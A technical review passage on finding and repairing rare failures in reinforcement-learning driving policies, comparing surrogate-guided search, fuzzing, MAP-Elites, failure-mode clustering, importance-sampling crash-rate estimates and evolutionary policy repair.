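Xu and colleagues allowed their genetic and hill-climbing searches up to 5,000 surrogate queries for each of 50 proposed tests, or 250,000 in total. Running that many scenarios in the simulator, at 40 seconds each, would take about 116 days. The surrogate, an ensemble of ten models, takes about 10 milliseconds per query, so the same evaluations take about 42 minutes.

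That comparison overstates the surrogate's advantage, since nobody would run 250,000 simulations to find 14 failures. A fairer comparison is with the number of failures random testing could find in the time the surrogate search takes, including training. On Parking, each of the ten models took about 20 minutes to train. The table makes this comparison using the yields above and two possible run times.

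| | 40 s per run | 2 s per run |
|---|---|---|
| Training ten models | 200 min | 200 min |
| 250,000 surrogate queries | 42 min | 42 min |
| 50 simulator runs | 33 min | 2 min |
| Total | 4.6 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Failures found by the surrogate search | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Random runs possible in the same time | 412 | 7,300 |
| Failures expected from those random runs | 4 | 73 |

The surrogate search finds more than three times as many failures as random testing when runs are slow, but only a fifth as many when they are fast. A repeat search on the same policy can reuse the trained models, so it needs no training time. In the time a repeat search takes, random testing would find about one failure at 40 seconds per run and 13 at 2 seconds. For repeat searches, the surrogate is clearly worth having when runs are slow and makes little difference when they are fast. These estimates assume that 1%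 of random tests find a failure, a rough figure based on about five failures in 500 tests.

Building valid roads may limit the search more than the surrogate's speed does. On DonkeyCar, hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours to produce 50 proposals because valid roads near its seeds were hard to build, while ranking took under half an hour.

Smaller models take less time to train, and the Indago-style classifier takes less than 10 minutes. Ramai replaced it with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and the average number of failures per 50 parking tests rose from 15.0 to 17.7. That count did not exclude replays of failures in the log.

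### Does guided search beat fast random testing?

Much of the disagreement concerns MDPFuzz, a testing method from 2022. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Like a genetic algorithm without crossover, MDPFuzz keeps a pool of scenarios and favours those where a small change alters the policy's reward the most. It mutates a scenario from the pool, runs the new version, and adds it to the pool if the reward fell or the policy passed through unfamiliar states. It judges which states are unfamiliar by fitting a statistical model to those seen so far. Its developers reported that this model helped it find more failures.

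Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, checked this in two ways. They first repaired the original code and repeated its timed experiments on four tasks. On three of them, a version without the familiarity model found more failures, partly because it completed many more tests. The original code included this simpler version for only one task, where it still spent time computing familiarity scores it never used.

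They then rewrote the method from scratch and gave every version 5,000 tests on seven tasks. Both versions found more failures than random testing on six of them. The simpler version did at least as well as full MDPFuzz on all seven, and found 33% more failures on CARLA. The familiarity model more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulator is slow.

All three methods tied on the seventh task, landing a spacecraft, which had the rarest failures, at about 0.5% of tests. To see why the methods tied, Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the outcomes of four million evenly spaced starts. The failures were clustered, so a search that learned from its results should have had an advantage, but small mutations did not help it exploit the clusters.

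Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five fuzzers, including an updated MDPFuzz chosen in response to that replication. They ran each method for 12 hours on each of three tasks and repeated everything five times. The table shows three of the methods on two of the tasks.

| Task and method | Tests in 12 hours | Valid crashes | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker, random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8% |
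| BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3% |
| BipedalWalker, QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6% |
| CARLA, random | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6% |
| CARLA, MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2% |
| CARLA, QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0% |

(QDFuzz searches for crashes that differ in behaviour as well as for crashes in general.)

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks, but its lead over random testing on Mountain Car was only 2%. On BipedalWalker, random testing beat four of the five fuzzers. The CARLA results are much less certain because the standard deviation of the number of crashes across repeats was 55% of the average for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz.

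The two studies agree, more than their headlines suggest, that mutating promising scenarios usually beats random testing and that elaborate guidance often takes more time than it saves. Mutation also needs a reasonable number of runs to build up its advantage. With only 50 runs on Parking, Xu and colleagues found an average of 0.7 novel failures using MDPFuzz without the familiarity model, 0.5 using it with the model and 0.5 using random testing.

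Neither study covers very rare failures. Kang and colleagues tested policies that failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random scenarios. The only task in either study with a lower failure rate was the spacecraft landing, where guidance did not help.

### Fixed time and fixed test counts

On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz found the fewest crashes of the three methods in 12 hours because it needed 0.33 seconds per test, while random testing needed 0.10. It would find the most if every method ran the same number of tests. At the yields in the table, 5,000 tests would produce about 278 crashes for QDFuzz, 166 for MDPFuzz and 90 for random testing.

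The run time at which the order changes is easy to work out. If a guided method adds $c$ seconds of computation to a run of $t$ seconds, it finds more failures per hour than random testing when

$$\frac{r_1}{t + c} > \frac{r_0}{t}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t > \frac{c\,r_0}{r_1 - r_0}.$$

For QDFuzz on BipedalWalker, $c$ is about 0.23 seconds, so the threshold is $0.23 \times 1.8/(5.6 - 1.8)$, or about 0.11 seconds. Each run took 0.10 seconds, so QDFuzz fell just short of paying for itself. In CARLA, where a run takes 18 seconds, an extra quarter of a second of computation would make little difference.

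Chang and colleagues compared an adversary trained by reinforcement learning with cross-entropy search, which repeatedly shifts its random sampling towards the scenarios that scored best. On a multi-lane highway, the adversary caused 155 failures per 1,000 runs and cross-entropy search caused 118. But a run took 7.2 seconds with the adversary and 2.2 seconds without it, so the adversary caused about 77 failures per hour and cross-entropy search about 193. If the adversary always adds 5 seconds, it would cause more failures per hour than cross-entropy search only where a run without it takes more than about 16 seconds.

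In the other scenario, a line of cars in a single lane, cross-entropy search did better on both measures, finding 528 failures per 1,000 runs compared with the adversary's 104. But the adversary's highway crashes were more severe, and it drove more like a normal car, so each crash may be more useful to an engineer.

Comparing methods at a fixed number of tests suits a tester who pays per run, for example on a test track or a licensed simulator. Comparing them at a fixed time is better for anyone limited by computer time, but the result depends on the hardware and on how well each method is programmed. It can also mislead if a search stops early. Two of the five fuzzers ran out of scenarios to mutate within four hours on Mountain Car and eight hours on BipedalWalker, so their totals do not represent 12 hours of searching. The safest practice is to report the number of tests, the total time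 and the training time, so that readers can make either comparison.

### Which published gains include training

Papers differ in whether they count the learned starter's training toward the search budget, and in how long their starters remain useful after engineers update the policy.

| Starter | Reported gain | Training in the budget? | After a policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest on Parking | 29% more novel failures in 50 runs | No: about 200 minutes | Needs new labels and probably retraining |
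| RIGAA's road builder | 25% more failures in two hours | No: about 7 hours | Works unchanged |
| Dynasto's adversary | 60% to 70% more valid failures in 4,000 runs | Yes: 3,000 of the 4,000 runs | Recordings need retesting |
| Adversary of Chang and colleagues | 31% more failures in 1,000 runs | Training time not given | Probably needs retraining |

RIGAA shows how much this matters. Its builder's 2.5 million training steps took about 7 hours with the cheap stand-in score. In the real simulator, at 10 seconds or more per step, they would have taken at least 289 days. The break-even formula works in hours as well as runs. With 25.7 failures per two-hour search against 20.6 for a random start, it gives

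$$7 \times \frac{25.7}{25.7 - 20.6} \approx 35 \text{ hours}.$$

A tester who runs a single two-hour search would do better to spend all nine hours on the plain genetic algorithm. The builder becomes worthwhile at about the fifteenth search. A team that tests every new version of its software could realistically run that many, because the same builder works for all of them. The maze builder took longer to train, about 14 hours. Neither figure includes the engineer's work on the reward and training settings, which Humeniuk and colleagues list among the method's main difficulties.

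DreamTest's surrogate is tied more closely to one policy because part of it imitates that policy's actions. Xu and colleagues suggest querying the real policy instead. If that works, the part of the surrogate that predicts how the car and its surroundings move could be reused after the policy is updated, and only the failure predictions would need new data.

When a starter still works after the policy is updated, the tester can spread the runs used to train it across all the versions it serves. In the earlier example with a gain from 1% to 1.2%, using the starter on ten versions reduces the break-even budget from 6,000 runs to 600 per version. This assumes the gain stays the same, which is optimistic if engineers fix the failures the starter is good at finding.

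### Choosing a method

A tester should begin with a few hundred random runs, or an overnight batch if runs are fast, to measure the run time and get a first estimate of the failure rate. Both affect the choice.

Random testing is enough if it already finds failures faster than engineers can review them, or if they only need to know whether the policy fails at all and $3/r_0$ runs fit in the budget. It is also hard to beat when a run takes a fraction of a second.

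If random testing is too slow, the next method to try is a plain genetic search with a graded score. It has no training time to recover, and its own computation is negligible when a run takes several seconds or more. The tester should give it at least several hundred runs and compare it with random testing over the same number of hours.

A learned start is worth trying early if the policy's training log already exists, because a simple surrogate trains in minutes and 50 runs are enough to reveal a large gain. If the starter needs hours of training or thousands of simulator runs, the tester should first calculate the break-even budget using half the published gain. The tester should go ahead only if the testing planned for all the policy versions the starter will serve comfortably exceeds that budget. The exception is when random testing finds no failures and the genetic search's near-miss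 scores have stopped improving. The yield without a starter is then close to zero, and the tester needs at least $T + 1/r_1$ runs to expect even one failure.

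## Measuring how many kinds of failure have been found

A genetic algorithm can produce a long list of failures from a single weakness. Once one scenario scores well, the algorithm breeds from it, and after a few generations much of the population is small variations on it. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes this as a collapse toward one best-performing individual. If a policy brakes too late when a car cuts in at 20 m, it will probably also brake too late at 20.5 m and 21 m, and the search may record all three.

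On DonkeyCar, Xu and colleagues found an average of 3.8 novel failures per run with the genetic algorithm, in 1.1 groups of similar behaviour, and 12.2 with ranking, in 4.8 groups. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that a search should find failures throughout the region where a system fails, not just in one part of it.

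### Removing near-duplicates

The simplest remedy is to discard tests that are too close together. Dynasto does this twice. During the search, it drops a new candidate whose rescaled genes lie within a distance of 0.05 of an earlier candidate's. This filter is loose, since two scenarios that differ only in one car's starting speed count as distinct once the difference reaches 0.45 m/s, or 5% of the 9 m/s range.

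The same filter can also discard distinct tests. Two unrelated recordings of the adversary can have neighbouring numbers, so switching between them barely changes the gene. If the other genes match, Dynasto drops the second scenario as a duplicate.

After the search, a second filter compares how the failures ended. It takes the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight steps before the crash, three numbers per step, and merges failures whose 24 numbers are close. Humeniuk and colleagues set the threshold for merging using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand. This filter catches scenarios that start differently but end in the same crash, which a comparison of starting conditions would miss.

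### Difference as a second objective

Removing duplicates makes the count more accurate but doesn't direct the search to unexplored areas. Indago-Nexus tries to do this by scoring each candidate test on the surrogate's predicted chance of failure and on the candidate's distance from the tests already chosen. It keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores, then picks as the next test either the one with the highest predicted chance of failure or the one with the best compromise between the two scores.

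Bartlett and colleagues compared the compromise version with Indago's genetic algorithm over 50 runs. On Parking, the compromise version found fewer failures than the genetic algorithm (a median of 10, compared with 14.5), but its failures fell into 7 groups rather than 5. On DonkeyCar, it covered 5.5 groups, compared with 3 for the genetic algorithm. On Humanoid, both methods covered one group.

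The DonkeyCar result is weaker than it looks. The interquartile range across runs was six groups, which is larger than the median. Bartlett and colleagues recommend the compromise pick, but on DonkeyCar the version that picked the most likely failure covered slightly more groups (6). In that version's median run, all 50 tests failed, though many of them may be replays, because the search starts from recorded failures and the count did not exclude them. The compromise pick clearly helped only on Parking, where it covered 7 groups compared with 4.

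This distance compares scenarios, not behaviours. Two parking tests can have quite different sets of occupied spaces and still end with the car hitting a neighbouring vehicle in the same way.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which maintains variety through its rule for which tests survive. The tester chooses a few features and divides their ranges into a grid. Each cell keeps only the best test found with feature values in its ranges, so a test competes only with others in the same cell.

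*DeepHyperion* (2021) applies this to lane keeping. It finds a road's position on each axis with

$$x_i = \lfloor \alpha_i f_i \rfloor,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of the feature, $\alpha_i$ sets the width of the cells, and the brackets mean rounding down. The fitness of a road is the smallest value of $w/2 - d$ during the drive, where $w$ is the lane's width and $d$ is the car's distance from the lane's centre. In a 4 m lane it is 2 m for a perfectly centred car and negative once the car's centre has left the lane. Lower is better for the tester.

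Take a grid with two features, the number of turns ($\alpha = 1/2$) and the radius of the tightest bend in metres ($\alpha = 1/30$). Suppose that six random roads fill these cells:

| Tightest bend | 1 turn | 2–3 turns | 4–5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–89 m | 1.6 | 1.3 | empty |
| 30–59 m | 1.1 | 0.4 | empty |
| Under 30 m | 0.5 | −0.2 | empty |

The algorithm repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates its road, runs the new road and tries to place it:

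1. It picks the 0.4 road. Mutation tightens a bend to 25 m, and the car leaves the lane by 0.6 m. The cell for that kind of road already holds a failure, so the new one is discarded.
2. It picks the 1.3 road. Mutation bends it into four gentle turns, and the margin is 0.9 m. The cell is empty, so the road stays.
3. It picks that new road. Mutation tightens a bend to 50 m, and the car leaves the lane by 0.1 m. This is a failure in an empty cell, and it stays.

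The search has now found three failures of two kinds and has tried eight of the nine kinds of road. An ordinary genetic algorithm that kept the best four roads would have thrown away the 0.9 road in step 2, and the failure in step 3 descends from that road.

The rule in step 1, never to replace a road that already causes a failure, comes from *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023). The paper also runs the search several times, pools the grids and calculates the share of failing roads in each cell. It calls this share a failure probability, but the share is calculated from roads that the search kept because the car drove badly on them, so ordinary roads with the same features may be much safer.

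The grid's usefulness depends on its features. To choose them, DeepHyperion's developers rated 440 random roads on how smooth and complex they were and how many directions they covered, then looked for measurements that matched the ratings. The best measurements matched only moderately, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.66. Adding features also makes the grid grow quickly, since three features with ten steps each give 1,000 cells.

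### Where random testing won

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared MAP-Elites with random testing, MDPFuzz and novelty search. Novelty search ignores fitness and favours tests in which the policy behaves unlike anything seen so far, measured by the average distance to the three most similar behaviours.

The researchers used three tasks, none of which is road driving. Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker are the spacecraft and walking-robot tasks from the fuzzing studies, and in Taxi a policy moves around a small grid to collect and deliver a passenger. The researchers ran 5,000 tests with each method and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The table gives the number of failures relative to random testing.

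| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

The Lunar Lander result is encouraging for rare failures, because spacecraft landing was also the task on which Mazouni and Gotlieb found that MDPFuzz's guidance made no difference. On Taxi, novelty search and MDPFuzz both did worse than random testing. Novelty search probably did worse because it measured behaviour there by the number of actions before the pick-up and the drop-off, and a trip can be unusually long without anything going wrong.

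Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. Mazouni and colleagues divided behaviour into a grid of 2,500 cells and counted the cells that contained a failure. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing did, and novelty search in 138% more. Neither method differed significantly from random testing on the other two tasks.

Even the Lunar Lander gain depends on how Mazouni and colleagues described behaviour. Their grid recorded where and how fast the spacecraft first touched the ground. When they compared the final states of the failed runs instead, the diversity searches did up to 30% worse than random testing. The researchers suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then crashed into the same edge of the landscape.

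On Bipedal Walker, novelty search's results depended on which of four behaviour measures it used. It found 90% more failures than random testing with one measure and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites found at least 11.5% more failures than random testing with all four, so it is the safer choice when a tester has no features already known to work.

### Grouping failures by what happened

A tester can also sort failures after the search, without changing the search itself. Dynasto does this by turning each failure into a sequence of events. At every step of the run, a program uses a list of rules to assign a code. The codes include 0 if nothing notable happens, 2 if the policy's car cuts in ahead of the adversary, 6 if the adversary cuts in ahead of the policy's car, 7 if the adversary brakes ahead of the policy's car in the same lane, and 999 for a collision.

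Dynasto then compares sequences by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The first sequence below is an example from the paper, and the others are invented.

| Failure | Sequence | Edits from A |
|---|---|---|
| A: adversary cuts in, then brakes | 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | – |
| B: the same, one step earlier | 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | 1 |
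| C: policy's car cuts in | 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 0 999 | 3 |
| D: as A, four steps later | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | 4 |

Next, Dynasto builds a graph that links each failure to its nearest neighbours. A link between two failures at distance $d$ has strength $1/(1+d)$, so the link between A and B has strength 0.5. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, then divides the graph into groups with many strong links inside them and few between them. Each group is a failure mode. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned the number of neighbours and the distance measure on about 100 scenarios that they had already sorted into seven groups.

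For each policy, this reduced roughly 200 failures to about 12 modes. The genetic algorithm found about 10% more modes than random starting conditions did, but the difference was not significant. Most of its extra failures were therefore probably more examples of modes that random starts also found.

In the table, failure D is further from A than C is, even though D is the same crash as A after a longer quiet spell and C has a different driver at fault. Deleting the zeros before comparing would fix this, since A, B and D would all become 6 7 7 999. A smaller flaw is that Dynasto adds the codes of events that coincide, and the sum can match the code for a different event. For example, a sideswipe by the policy's car (1) while the adversary brakes in the same lane (7) gives 8, the code for braking in a different lane.

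Some of the 12 modes may therefore be the same fault with different timing. When Humeniuk and colleagues watched the recordings, they described only five patterns, such as changing lanes into a car alongside or failing to brake for a slowing car ahead. One of the five appeared in only one of the two policies.

### The number of clusters can decide the winner

Every grouping method has a setting that controls how finely it divides the failures, and changing it can reverse a comparison between two search methods. Suppose search method A finds cars running off the road to the left at one kind of bend and to the right at another. Search method B finds cars running off only to the left, but at five kinds of bend. With two clusters, one for each side, A covers two and B covers one. With six clusters, one for each combination of side and kind of bend found, A still covers two and B covers five.

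Indago and Indago-Nexus choose a single number of clusters with the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, but well-separated clusters may not correspond to different faults. Xu and colleagues instead repeated their comparison with every number of clusters from 2 to 40. They described each failure with measurements from throughout the run, such as the car's distance from the centre of the road at each step. They used the same clusters for every method and counted how many contained failures found by each method.

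With ranking, DreamTest covered the most clusters on Parking and Humanoid across almost the whole range of cluster counts. On DonkeyCar, several simpler surrogates covered more when the clusters were few and broad, while DreamTest covered the most when they were many and narrow. Using a single cluster count on DonkeyCar could therefore have put either DreamTest or a simpler surrogate ahead.

The sweep does not separate variety from quantity. A method with 12 failures can cover at most 12 clusters, and as clusters get narrower, the number of clusters a method covers approaches its total number of failures. Drawing the same number of failures at random from each method before counting would make the comparison fairer. Xu and colleagues point out that clusters are only a stand-in for distinct faults.

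### Why a count of modes is not a failure rate

None of these measures gives the probability that the policy will fail on the road. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) expresses the crash rate as a sum over the dangerous scenarios, each weighted by how often it occurs, and a grid or a list of modes does not include those weights.

A policy's crash rate can depend more on how often traffic triggers each failure mode than on how many modes the policy has. Suppose one policy has a single failure mode, which traffic triggers once every 1,000 miles, and another has ten modes, each triggered once every million miles. The second policy crashes once every 100,000 miles, a hundred times less often than the first.

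The share of tests that fail is no better as an estimate, because the search favours dangerous tests. Importance sampling, the general method behind the failure-rate estimate of Uesato and colleagues, corrects for a known bias of this kind. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimate from $N$ tests as

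$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 if it passes. A failure in a scenario that the tests made 500 times as common counts for only 1/500 of a failure.

For example, suppose one in 1,000 encounters on the road is a close cut-in, and a tester runs 1,000 tests, half of them close cut-ins. Within each type of encounter, the tester samples scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in traffic.

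| Encounter | Share in traffic | Share in tests | Weight | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 | 10 |
| Any other | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The raw failure share is 1%. The corrected estimate is $10 \times 0.002/1{,}000$, or one failure per 50,000 encounters. Random testing would need about 500,000 runs to produce ten failures at that rate.

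The estimate is unbiased but can still be badly wrong. A single failure among the other encounters would have raised it about a hundredfold, and 500 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the policy fails in fewer than 0.6% of such encounters. The tester can trust the estimate only with other reasons to think that ordinary encounters are very safe, or after running many more of them.

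Choosing $q$ well can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests a simple model of a car braking behind another, in which collisions come from a thin region at the edge of the permitted starting conditions. The true failure probability was 0.00845, which took 100 million plain samples to establish. Making the error ten times smaller took about 100 times as many samples with plain sampling, but only about ten times as many with importance sampling guided by a learned model of the failure region.

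### A crash rate for a complete driving system

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* is the most ambitious use of this method on driving. It builds simulated traffic from recordings of human drivers, then raises the probability of dangerous actions by the surrounding cars. The weight of a run is the product of $p/q$ over every action whose probability changed. If a driver would normally cut in once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulator raises that to once in ten, a run with that cut-in gets a weight of 0.001.

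Autoware.Universe crashes an estimated 0.00301 times per mile, or about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The test took around 3,500 episodes and 936 hours on several cloud machines.

A system that crashes this often doesn't need importance sampling. Plain simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles, or about 330 hours at 30 mph if the simulator runs in real time. Importance sampling becomes essential for a system as safe as a human driver, which by the same figures would crash about once in 330,000 miles. The Autoware result shows that the procedure works on a complete driving system, but it doesn't show how precise the procedure would be at that lower crash rate.

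The weights also can't correct for a poor model of traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations of dangerous situations because the other drivers often don't respond to the emergency. Real drivers brake or swerve when they notice danger. If simulated drivers don't, the estimated crash rate will be too high.

### Why genetic search lacks the probabilities

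A genetic algorithm can't supply $q(x)$, the probability of producing scenario $x$, because that probability depends on which parents were in the population, which depends on the scores of earlier scenarios, and so on back to the random start. To calculate $q(x)$, a tester would have to add up the probabilities of every search history that could have led to $x$.

Even a known $q$ would often be useless, because once the population has converged, the search has almost no chance of generating scenarios from some regions. The formula misses failures where $q$ is zero and gives a single failure an enormous weight where $q$ is tiny.

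A tester can still use the genetic algorithm's failures to design a separate sampling test. For example, they can fit a simple distribution $g$ around the known failure modes, then draw half of a fresh set of tests from $g$ and half from the ordinary traffic distribution $p$. The sampling distribution is then known, $q = (p + g)/2$, and no weight $p/q$ can exceed 2. If the search missed a failure mode, only the ordinary half is likely to reach it, at the same slow rate as random testing.

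## Improving the policy once its failures are known

Once a search has found a policy's failures, engineers can improve the policy by evolving its weights, retraining it on the failures, or evolving the mix of scenarios it trains on. Evolving the weights is the most direct use of a genetic algorithm, but it needs the most simulator runs and has the least evidence that it works for driving.

### Evolving the weights of a trained policy

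The usual method is to copy a trained network many times, change the copies slightly, test them all and breed from the best. Mustafaoglu, Pingali and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Evolutionary Policy Optimization*, combine this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their method (EPO) works as follows:

1. Train one network with PPO for 30,000 steps and fill the first population with copies of it.
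2. Score each of the eight networks by its average reward over five episodes, and keep the best three.
3. Make five children, each a weighted average of two of those three.
4. Add random noise to the weights of about 30% of the children, and train the others with PPO for another 500 steps.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

They tested it on two Atari games, giving every method the same computing time on each game.

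| Game and method | Training samples | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, PPO alone | 1.58 million | −8.0 | 1 |
| Pong, EPO | 2.36 million | −6.3 | 11 |
| Breakout, PPO alone | 1.12 million | 3.0 | 7 |
| Breakout, EPO | 0.82 million | 3.2 | 7 |
| Breakout, EPO without the trained start | 0.71 million | 2.6 | 6 |
| Breakout, evolution alone | 1.92 million | 0.4 | 2 |

The trained start and the PPO steps clearly matter, since evolution alone learned almost nothing. The gain over PPO is much less certain. On Pong, it is smaller than the spread the paper reports for either method, and on Breakout it comes mostly from needing 27% fewer samples. The Pong scores are also negative, which means the network was still losing, so these experiments improved weak policies, whereas a driving policy that needs repair is already good at nearly everything.

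Anyone reusing the method should check how it combines parents. The weights of a child are

$$c = \alpha p_1 + (1-\alpha)p_2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the weights of the parents and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their scores (the paper adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). The formula should favour the better parent, and does so when scores are positive. With scores of −6 and −8, however, $\alpha$ is 0.43, so the worse parent contributes more. Driving rewards are often negative too, and adding a constant that makes every score positive would fix this.

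Averaging networks is risky because the units inside a network have no fixed order. One network may use its first unit to detect cars on the left and its second to detect cars on the right, while an equally good network does the reverse. Averaging the two produces a child network in which both units respond to both sides, so it can't tell left from right. *Policy Optimization by Genetic Distillation* (2018) suggests that such damage may be why genetic algorithms had not proved useful for deep reinforcement learning. Its method trains the child to imitate its parents instead of mixing their weights. EPO probably avoids the worst of the problem because all its networks descend from one ancestor, so units in the same position still have roughly the same role.

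Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Genetic Soft Updates for Policy Evolution in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use no crossover at all. One network trains normally. From time to time, the program makes ten copies with random noise in their weights and runs the copies and the original on the same 10 to 20 test episodes. If a copy wins, the original moves part of the way towards it:

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.3\,\theta + 0.7\,\theta_{\text{best}}.$$

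If the original does better than the copies, training continues as before. An indoor robot trained this way reached its target in 90% of attempts after about an hour, compared with 60% for the same learning method without the copies. A simulated boat in waves reached a 98% success rate in 110 minutes, compared with about 82% in 160 minutes without the copies.

Marchesini and colleagues also used a formal verification tool, which calculates the share of possible sensor readings that would make the network break a rule. For the rule that the robot must turn left when obstacles are close in front and on the right, the share fell from 2.2% to zero. For the mirror-image rule, it fell from 9.1% to 4.8%. This check is attractive for rare failures because it does not depend on encountering them in a test. So far it has worked here on very small networks and one-step rules, but most driving failures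 develop over several seconds.

Very little of this work concerns driving. In *Proximal Policy Optimization with Evolutionary Mutations*, Czworkowski, Hornish and Yasin (2026) add noise to a policy's weights when training has almost stopped changing its behaviour, and keep the new weights only if they improve the training objective. On CarRacing, a simple top-down driving game, their method earned an average reward of 640, compared with −611 for PPO. But PPO finished none of its 15 test episodes, so the baseline policy had never learned to drive the track.

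*Autonomous Car Driving using Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Algorithm* (Milvydas, 2025) uses the opposite order, evolving networks in a racing simulator and then refining them with reinforcement learning. The combination achieved better rewards and lap times than either method alone. *Interactive Motion Planning Using Genetic-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning with Backup Strategy* (Hou, Gan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to real traffic. It uses a genetic algorithm to explore dangerous states during left turns across dense traffic, then distils what the algorithm finds into a reinforcement learning policy. Neither study starts with a competent driving policy and removes its rare failures.

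### Why rare failures make selection so expensive

A genetic algorithm can improve a policy only if its tests can tell better candidates from worse ones. For rare failures, this takes a very large number of runs. Suppose one candidate fails in a share $p_1$ of scenarios and another in a share $p_2$. The standard formula for the number of runs each candidate needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

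The 1.96 gives at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives about 4,700 runs. The table shows what this means for a population of 100 when one candidate fails half as often as another.

| Failure rates compared | Runs per candidate | Runs per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 | 5,500 |
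| 20% and 10% | 196 | 19,600 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 1 and 0.5 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 470 million |

At a minute per run, 470,000 runs would take one machine almost 11 months, and that is for one generation.

A genetic algorithm can make progress with less reliable comparisons than this, because a wrong choice in one generation can be corrected in the next. But EPO's five episodes per candidate would be far too few at these failure rates. A policy that fails 1% of the time passes all five in 95% of tests, and one that fails 0.5% of the time does so in 98%, so the two would nearly always tie.

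Short tests also let a worse copy replace the original network by luck. Marchesini and colleagues argue that their method cannot do harm, since the network changes only when a copy beats it. But suppose the original succeeds in 90% of episodes and each of ten copies succeeds in 85%. If each network is tested on its own ten random episodes, at least one copy will beat the original about 60% of the time. Marchesini and colleagues remove some of this luck by testing every network on the same episodes. Retesting the winner on new episodes before accepting it would remove much more.

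Testing candidates on known hard scenarios is the most effective way to reduce the number of test runs needed. If the current policy fails half the time on scenarios found by the earlier search, and a better candidate fails a quarter of the time, 55 runs per candidate are enough to show the improvement. That is 85 times fewer than with ordinary scenarios. This assumes that a candidate that does better on the hard scenarios also does better on the road.

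That assumption can easily fail, because the search favors any policy that passes the tests, even one that drives badly elsewhere. If most of the hard scenarios are cut-ins, a policy that brakes whenever a car appears in the next lane will pass nearly all of them. In ordinary traffic, the same policy would brake constantly and other cars might run into it. Because the set is small and fixed, evolution can even tune the weights to the exact distances and speeds in its 55 scenarios.

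If each generation uses a new sample of hard scenarios from a large pool of variations, it is much harder for the search to tune policies to particular scenarios. Ordinary scenarios can be left until the end. If the search tests 100 candidates on 55 hard scenarios in each of ten generations, then runs the best five on 4,700 ordinary ones, it needs 78,500 runs in total. Testing every candidate on the ordinary scenarios in every generation would take 4.7 million runs.

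Retraining a single policy avoids most of this computation. Gradient-based training uses information from every step of every episode, including how the reward changes as the car gets closer to a crash, whereas selection uses only the final score. The engineer then only has to compare the old policy with the new one, which takes about 9,400 runs at these failure rates. It therefore makes sense to try retraining first when repairing rare failures.

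### Retraining on the failures found

The simplest way to improve the policy is to add the failing scenarios to the training set and resume training, as Biagiola and Tonella did with their three controllers. A more targeted method starts each training episode shortly before the policy goes wrong. If a crash comes at step 180, most of an episode started from the beginning would cover driving the policy already does well.

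Each training episode has to start early enough for the policy to avoid the crash. A car travelling at 24 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs about 58 m to stop. If the episode starts 20 m behind a stopped car in a blocked lane, every action leads to a collision and the policy has nothing useful to learn.

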